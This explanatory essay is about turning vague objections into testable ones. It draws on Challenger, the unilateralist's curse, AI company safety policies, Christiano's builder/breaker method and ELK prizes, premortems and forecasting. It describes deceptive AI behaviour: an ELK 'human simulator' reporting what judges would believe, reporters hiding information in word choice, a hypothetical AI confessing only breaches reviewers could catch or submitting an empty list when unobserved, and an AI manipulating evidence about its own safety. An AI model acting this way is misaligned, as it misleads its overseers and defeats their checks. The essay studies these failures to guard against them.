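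The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to please a major customer. Vaughan calls the launch a mistake by people who were following the rules. Either way, the objectors and the people who could have helped them did not know enough about each other's views. While Thiokol conferred privately, the top decision-maker at Marshall was listing whom to call to cancel the launch. When Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching, NASA asked whether anyone had anything to add, and the engineers in Utah said nothing. Boisjoly had not changed his mind, but he believed that managers were entitled to decide after hearing an engineer out.

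Even without understanding O-rings, NASA's managers could have seen that the engineers' objection deserved a good deal of weight, because the engineers so rarely objected. Vaughan reports that this was the first time they had recommended against a launch the night before it. If they had typically objected to one sound launch in five, the chance of their letting all 24 earlier flights pass would have been 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%.

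Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. The 13 charts gave temperatures for only two of the earlier flights, and Tufte argued that a single graph of seal damage against temperature for all of them would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the other temperatures, which Boisjoly had asked for in September 1985 but never received. They add that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which differed by 11°F on the cold flight of January 1985, and that it scores every kind of damage, although the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past the seals.

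This is a good defence of the engineers, but it does not show that the evidence was missing. The statisticians found a strong effect of temperature in the flight records, so a delay of a few days might have given somebody time to collect that data. Nobody can know whether a better graph would have changed the managers' minds.

### Ten people with a veto

Letting any engineer stop anything, a tempting response to Challenger, would allow one person to decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains what goes wrong when a single member of a group has that power. It starts with cases where any member can act alone. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and it took only one landowner who thought that a few would do little harm.

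In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action and go ahead if the estimate is positive. Everyone means well, and their errors are independent and lean neither way. If each person has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that somebody goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the action's harm equals one standard deviation of people's errors in judging it. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 58% in a group of five and 82% in a group of ten. The most optimistic person decides for the group, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

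A veto has the same effect in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. If ten people at Anna's company each wrongly object to 10% of sound plans, independently of one another, and any of them can stop a plan, the company will stop about 65% of sound plans (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

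The company could require more than one objection. Suppose each of the ten also objects to 30% of flawed plans and judges independently of the others.

| Objections needed to stop a plan | Sound plans stopped | Flawed plans stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 97% |
| Two | 26% | 85% |
| Three | 7% | 62% |

Each of these people is three times as likely to object when a plan is flawed. But somebody objects to most plans, so an objection from at least one of the ten is only about 1.5 times as likely when the plan is flawed. Stopping only when a second person objects removes more than half of the false alarms and still catches most of the flaws. This rule would also have stopped the Challenger launch, because both Boisjoly and Thompson kept objecting. But it works much less well if the second person is only repeating the first, and it fails when the one person who has noticed a flaw can't persuade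 anyone else.

### Holding back, and being answered

People with a veto can also restrain themselves. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person estimate a plan's probable value on the assumption that everyone else wants to go ahead, since their veto only makes a difference in that case. One worked example concerns the power to act rather than to veto. A person deciding alone should go ahead on any positive estimate, but if four people can each act, each should wait for an estimate about one standard deviation above zero. By the same reasoning, Anna should be more reluctant to use a veto if nine colleagues also have one.

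An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also considers leaving the decision to the group or to an institution while continuing to disagree with it, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Deference prevents the most extreme member from deciding for everyone, but it does not correct the person or body that decides instead. Boisjoly deferred in this way while still disagreeing, and the shuttle flew. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

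A temporary hold is a milder power than a veto. Suppose each of the ten people may stop a plan once, for one day, without giving a reason. A sound plan will draw one wrong objection on average (10 × 10%), so it will lose about a day. Such a short delay usually does little harm, whereas under the permanent veto the company would lose 65% of its sound plans. A hold that expires also sets no precedent, which would have answered Mulloy's complaint about a new launch rule. It is useful only if something can change before it runs out. At Cape Canaveral the weather would probably have changed, since forecasters expected 40 to 50°F by the afternoon, which was much warmer than the morning but still colder than the engineers wanted.

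The company could also name someone who must hear and answer every serious objection. No such person heard Boisjoly. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass the matter up, although a deputy had suggested alerting the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich. Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich late that night about the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director told the Commission that he would not have launched if he had known. That was easy to say after the disaster, but he should at least have had the choice.

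An answerer can overrule the objector, so a false alarm may take up no more than an hour. But the answerer has to hear the full objection. At 5 am on launch day, Reinartz and Mulloy told the director of Marshall that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold and that the issue was resolved. They showed him Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch, and he was satisfied. He later said that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed launching. Anna's company should therefore let her speak to the answerer herself and require a written explanation of why the plan is going ahead.

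### Do leaders wait for the problems they understand?

NASA's managers could understand the concern they overruled, but Wei Dai's 2025 argument is about dangers that the leaders of AI companies don't understand at all. The argument began as a bad feeling about a philosopher's new job. If leaders hold back a release only for problems they understand, solving those problems brings the release closer and leaves less time to work on the obscure ones. Dai concluded that work on well-understood problems may be worth little or even do harm, and that making an obscure problem clear is almost as good as solving it.

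Suppose researchers will need five years to solve a clear problem and eight to solve an obscure one. If leaders wait only for a solution to the clear problem, they will release the system in year five, three years too early. If extra researchers solve the clear problem by year three, the release will be five years too early. If somebody instead gets the leaders to understand the obscure problem in time, they will wait until year eight.

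The conclusion changes if leaders don't wait. If competition makes them release the system in year four whatever happens, the extra researchers help, because the system will have one unsolved problem instead of two.

Several readers thought this more realistic. One expected companies to go ahead even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. NASA went ahead despite a known risk. Thiokol briefed the agency on the seal problems in August 1985, and Robison and colleagues report that NASA chose to keep flying during the redesign because waiting would have grounded the shuttle for two years.

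Dai also considered a reply attributed to Paul Christiano, who devised amplification. The reply is that researchers may have to work on clear problems, such as aligning today's models, to gain the knowledge and skill they need for harder ones, such as aligning AI that people can't supervise directly. Dai would ask whether some problems are more obscure still, and so safer and more valuable to work on. That question does not refute the reply, because if most of what researchers need to know comes from work on present models, avoiding that work would delay progress on the obscure problems too.

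Other readers questioned how much the obscure problems matter. One thought that many researchers expect today's neglected problems to become obvious as AI improves, in which case it makes sense to have solutions ready. Another argued that a problem is more likely to be harmless the longer it goes without anyone describing a concrete catastrophe it could cause. This inference is reasonable as long as people have been trying to find one.

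Dai and one commenter arrived at a more modest proposal, to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't base decisions only on the ones they can. This doesn't help a company choose which release to stop, because it applies equally to all of them. But it is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof. If some dangers are invisible to the people in charge, critics will often be unable to demonstrate them, and a company that waits for a demonstration will miss them.

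### Who can stop an AI company?

In principle, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, puts the burden on the developer. Once an AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, the developer "should make a strong argument" that it won't. This matters for someone like Anna because a reviewer can find such an argument unconvincing without proving that the system is dangerous. Under the policy, developers of AI that can automate research should also consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence about its own safety. If it might have, an absence of documented problems is less reassuring than usual.

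However, these are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the one on sabotage, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The change also weakens Dai's premise that leaders will wait until the problems they understand are solved, since Anthropic no longer promises to wait.

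Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Its leaders can therefore stop for a hunch, but the clarification gives no one else the power to make them stop. The company has also expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches of the policy, and lets them ask informally about possible ones, but an employee with a vague sense of danger may have no breach to report. Mulloy made the same distinction in 1986. He reasoned that because NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints, nobody had broken one, and he did not need to tell Aldrich.

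Outside assessors began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. An assessor who finds a document or test result that contradicts a company's safety case can show it to others, but one who has only a bad feeling depends on what the company has agreed to do about it. Thiokol's own representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay after his managers gave in. NASA's staff told him that the decision was not his concern and they would pass on his views in an advisory capacity. An assessor who can inspect and advise but cannot pause anything is in much the same position. Assessors probably shouldn't have a permanent veto, for the reasons that apply to Anna's ten colleagues. A company could instead let the assessor impose one short hold on a release, and require a named executive to reply in writing before it ends.

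## How can a vague objection be turned into a testable one?

Putting a plan on hold is useful only if somebody uses the time to find out what the objector has noticed. Anna and her colleagues can do that in several ways, and most of them don't require her to name the faulty step, which she can't do.

### Telling a story in which the plan fails

Christiano, who devised amplification, alternates between thinking of a way to train a safe AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which that method produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. The story needn't be likely. If it contradicts nothing he knows about the world, he changes the method or looks for another.

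He starts on paper because thinking of one failure is quicker than measuring how a method behaves, and because he wants methods that will still work on AI that doesn't exist yet. In 2021 he guessed he had a 25% to 50% chance of finding a method that survived, and he expected a lot of practical work to follow.

One researcher who summarised Christiano's approach worried that a critic can tell a story of failure about any method. Developers never fully control what an AI learns, so the critic can always say that it will misbehave in some situation they failed to consider. This is much like Boris's general objection. Christiano answered that he might begin with such a story but would then press for details about what the AI learned instead, why that did well in training, and why it is dangerous afterwards.

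Some stories fail at this point. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom, then realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. But he found the same difficulty when he imagined a simpler model that was still unfamiliar to people, so he kept the objection even though he dropped the original story. The researcher accepted all this but doubted they could use the method, because it depends so much on judging when a story has enough detail.

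### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, apply the method to a plan that may give a reader the same feeling Anna had. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and chooses the one whose predicted video people would like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. To predict that picture, the AI would have to work out that the camera had been tampered with, but nobody watching the video would know.

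The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on easy cases, in which people can tell what happened, and reward it for answers that people judge correct. They hope it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

An objector might find nothing wrong with the easy cases or the judges and still distrust the proposal. Christiano and colleagues ask what besides an honest reporter could earn the same reward. Their answer is a reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that belief. They call this reporter the human simulator and the honest one the direct translator.

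| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A clumsy theft | The thief taking it | It is gone | It is gone |
| A theft with a faked picture | The diamond | It is gone | It is there |

Training includes only cases like the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers, so the reward can't favour the honest one. It may even favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 1% of the easy cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99%.

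The unease is now a specific claim that the training rewards modeling the judges well at least as much as it rewards honesty. Chen found the same problem in the confession rule. An AI that confesses the six breaches reviewers would find and leaves out the other four is a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a plan, and a breaker, who attacks it. To win, the breaker has to argue that the AI understood the question, had the information to answer correctly, and still gave a clearly wrong answer. The builder may reply that the breaker's story is impossible, or propose something new. For example, the builder could propose having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the videos truthfully. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software faults, and an observer doesn't think to check that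 one. Training would then penalize a reporter that imitated the observer. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred faults. That reporter would pass the training and still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands.

Both players may leave out details, as mathematicians do in an informal proof. But if the breaker can't make a vague counterexample precise when asked, Christiano and colleagues take that as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far. Anna could hold herself to the same rule.

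### What 197 proposals met

In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ways to train the reporter. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample that the Center had already listed. The Center then published new counterexamples to the winning approaches.

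One winner used the fact that small changes in the world should usually produce small changes in an honest answer. For example, a thief might raise a screen showing a false picture of the room, doing it faster in each of a series of thefts. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so the camera misses it. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly identical, and the direct translator reports both. The human simulator reports only the ninth, so developers could penalise sudden changes in the answer. The Center replied that the AI might store what it knows as sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but a large change to the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answer would also seem to change suddenly.

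Other entrants wanted to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. In the Center's counterexample, a dishonest reporter hides useful information in its choice of words. Some entrants blocked that trick, so the Center had to imagine a reporter that hid the information in invented but believable details about the world. It gave these entrants prizes because its reply needed a further pessimistic assumption. An objector can also compare stories by how much each one has to assume.

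The contest let researchers reject many ideas without building them. But the counterexamples were imaginary, and they show only that a method could fail.

### When a possible failure is not enough

If every plan has some plausible way to fail, a breaker will reject all of them, and the company will learn as little as it does from the critic who objects to everything. Christiano is betting that some method can survive. Even if he is right, this standard is better suited to choosing what to research next than to deciding whether a company should use a particular plan, because the company has to compare that plan with imperfect alternatives.

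A commenter on the essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* complained that the method drives researchers into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. A breaker says that the AI might learn to seek the reward itself and then tamper with it. The commenter suspected that early training would lead the AI to value diamonds before it understood how people were training it, and thought that experiments could help settle the question. But researchers who accept the breaker's story as decisive move on to increasingly strange plans without finding out whether the story is true.

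The essay's author replied that a builder may make this argument or run the experiment. But the author admitted a bias against experiments, because results from current systems may not hold for far more capable ones. The commenter conceded that the complaint was about how people had seemed to use the method in practice.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* also describes a probabilistic version of the game. The builder claims only that the plan will probably work, and states the assumptions that make the breaker's story unlikely. The breaker must then argue that this story and others like it are together too likely to ignore. The essay warns against mistaking a breaker's "what if" for a prediction.

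A footnote describes someone much like Anna, a breaker who vaguely senses that the whole plan is doomed but can find only small technical faults. It recommends reporting those faults anyway. If the feeling is wrong, the builder still gets useful corrections, and if it is right, the breaker can rule out one version of the plan after another. But Anna should tell her colleagues that the small faults are not her main worry. Otherwise they may fix them all and expect her to be satisfied.

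### A bad step or a bad conclusion

Once an objector has a counterexample, they need to work out what it refutes. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), a philosophical dialogue set in a classroom, uses the example of a rule about solids with flat faces. The number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, is supposed to equal 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a teacher offers a proof that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals two. The teacher imagines the solid as hollow and made of rubber, removes a face, stretches the rest flat, and divides it into triangles. The triangles are then removed one at a time, which is supposed to leave the total unchanged until only one remains. A pupil doubts this last step. "Suspicion is not criticism," the teacher replies, so the pupil gives a case where the step fails. Taking a triangle out of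 the middle removes a face but no edges or corners, which changes the total. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step of the proof while the formula still holds for the cube. The teacher responds by trying to repair the proof.

Another pupil suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. It refutes the rule, so it is a global counterexample. It also refutes a step of the proof, since nobody can remove one face of this solid and stretch the rest flat.

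Suppose the argument for the confession rule includes the claim that reviewers find every breach on short jobs. If they miss four of the ten breaches on a short job, that claim is false, but the rule still worked if the AI listed all ten. An objector who finds such an example should ask the company to repair its argument, and shouldn't yet say that the plan will fail. Chen's AI, which hands in an empty list when the reviewers leave, is a counterexample to the plan's conclusion. An objector who finds an example like that should look for which step in the argument is wrong.

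The faulty step may not be among those the company wrote down. Currie, discussing Lakatos, explains that when a case refutes a conclusion but none of the stated premises, the argument must contain a hidden premise. Anna accepts that the reviewers are competent and that six months is a fair trial, and both can be true in Chen's case. So the company must also be assuming that what the AI confesses doesn't depend on what the reviewers can find. Anna could discover this assumption by looking for a case in which the plan fails, without first rejecting any step.

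Defenders of a rule can also evade a counterexample by changing their definitions. One of Lakatos's pupils says that the hollow cube is a monster, not a proper solid. When the class turns to two triangular pyramids joined along an edge, for which the total is 3, he changes the definition again. An exasperated classmate suggests defining a solid as anything that obeys the rule. A company would be doing the same if it started calling a list honest just because it had passed.

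### Trying words against the feeling

Anna may not yet be able to say what is wrong with the proposal. Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist, developed a technique called Focusing for people who sense a problem but can't put it into words. The person attends to the feeling as a whole, without arguing with it, and waits for a word or phrase to come to mind. They compare the phrase with the feeling and change it until it seems to fit, which often brings a sense of relief.

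Anna might try "the reviewers are careless" and feel nothing. "Six months is too short" might seem closer, but a longer trial wouldn't reassure her. When she tries "it will only ever confess what we could have caught", the feeling shifts, and she has a claim that Chen can check against the scoring rules.

The phrase she settles on may not describe the true cause of her unease. Her only test is whether it feels right, and people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their judgements. Even good results in therapy would not show that such phrases are accurate, since a patient can benefit from a description that is wrong about the cause.

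Her colleagues could test her explanation for her unease by writing several versions of the plan, some with secret recordings and some with other changes, and asking how uneasy each one makes her. If her explanation is right, the recordings should affect her unease more than the length of the trial does.

### Assuming that the plan has failed

A group can do something similar with a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein recommends in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader explains a plan and then tells everyone to imagine that it has failed badly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until all of them are recorded, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. Klein wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak. In one of his examples, a team was developing software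 for planning air campaigns, and a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field.

The research review *The premortem* calls the academic literature thin and corrects Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 experiment he cited found that people gave about 30% more reasons, but the experimenters did not assess whether those reasons were any good.

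Veinott and colleagues later tested the method more directly by asking 178 students to assess a university's plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed only its drawbacks or both its advantages and drawbacks. That is an improvement only if the students had been too confident, since the exercise would presumably lower confidence in a sound plan too.

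Gallop and Bischoff's experiment is better evidence that premortems find real problems. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, either by holding a premortem or by brainstorming. A panel of experts judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both original and plausible, and had suggested better changes to the plan. The premortem teams were also more likely to identify serious problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

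*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all, in which people predicted sports results or set themselves goals, such as solving a number of anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less overconfident, but they blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Participants worked alone on their own predictions, so a team reviewing a colleague's plan may behave differently. Still, Anna's company should watch for a list of causes that is full of reckless competitors and new laws but omits the scoring rules.

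People in a premortem assume the plan has failed, so they will produce reasons for failure even when the plan is sound. The company shouldn't treat a long list of reasons as evidence of a flaw until somebody has checked them.

### Writing down a number and a date

If Anna still can't explain her objection, she can at least predict something that would follow from it. For example, she could write that there is a 70% chance that, by 1 March, secret recordings will show the AI leaving out more than half of the breaches that reviewers missed. That is a better prediction than "This plan will fail", which may take years to come true, and people may disagree about whether it has.

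A common way to score such forecasts is to subtract the probability from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't, then square the result. Lower scores are better. Anna's 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If Anna makes ten forecasts at 70% and seven come true, her average is 0.21, so her feelings were informative. If only five come true, her average is 0.29, which is worse than if she had answered 50% every time.

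Ten forecasts aren't many. Someone who guessed by tossing a coin would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time, but at least 35 out of 50 right only about 0.3% of the time. Anna should also make forecasts about the plans she feels comfortable with, or nobody will be able to count the problems she missed. Even a good record would cover only present systems.

Betting, as Aaronson did on the P≠NP proof, adds a cost for being wrong. But nobody could collect on a bet that AI will destroy humanity, so someone who fears this has to bet on an earlier sign of it.

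### Asking an AI to look

An AI can search for flaws faster than Anna's colleagues can. The company should ask it for a specific case in which an AI would earn the full reward while hiding something, because Chen can check such a case with a few minutes' arithmetic. Asking only whether the plan is flawed is less useful, since the AI can nearly always write a convincing argument that it is.

The 2026 experiments on AI-written mathematics showed that an AI critic can miss real flaws and can learn to mark correct work as wrong. A company that trains its own critic should therefore reward it only for cases that pass a check.

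The company can also test the AI critic before relying on it. Suppose it takes ten plans it has good reason to think are sound and adds a serious flaw to a copy of each. If the critic reports a fatal flaw in nine of the altered plans and eight of the originals, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, however intelligent the reports seem. If it reports a fatal flaw in six of the altered plans and one of the originals, the ratio is 6, as good as critic B's. Flaws that people know how to plant may be easier to find than the one troubling Anna, so the test probably overstates how well the critic would do on her objection.

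### When to let an objection go

Suppose critic B's objection to a plan raises the estimated chance of a fatal flaw to 24%, and the company then runs three tests, each of which would find 40% of fatal flaws. If the tests are independent, all three will miss a fatal flaw 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time. If none of them finds a flaw, the estimated chance of one falls to about 6%. That is close to the estimate before B objected, and the company can reasonably go ahead.

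But perhaps none of the three methods can find half of all fatal flaws, and each method finds 80% of the rest. Each still finds 40% overall, but all three miss a flaw about half the time, so finding nothing lowers the chance of a fatal flaw only to about 14%. That is above the 10% threshold used earlier for a month's delay, so the company should still wait if waiting could reveal something new. Before it counts a failed search against an objection, it should ask whether the search would have found the kind of flaw the objector seems to have in mind. For example, if everyone in a premortem trained under the same teacher, they may find very little that the teacher missed.

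If Anna names a worry, the company fixes it, and she immediately feels just as strongly about something else, she may be reacting to the people or the subject rather than the plan. Or each repair may have moved the fault somewhere harder to see. To check, her colleagues could show her some anonymous plans, including a few that have worked well for years, and see whether she dislikes those as much.

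It helps to agree at the start on how long to search for the flaw and what result would end the search. If Anna has described how the plan could fail, tried to put her feeling into words, and made forecasts that did not come true, she should stop asking other people to act on her doubt. She doesn't have to say she now believes in the plan. She can keep her forecasts on file and return to them if the company changes the plan or the AI does something the plan's makers did not expect.
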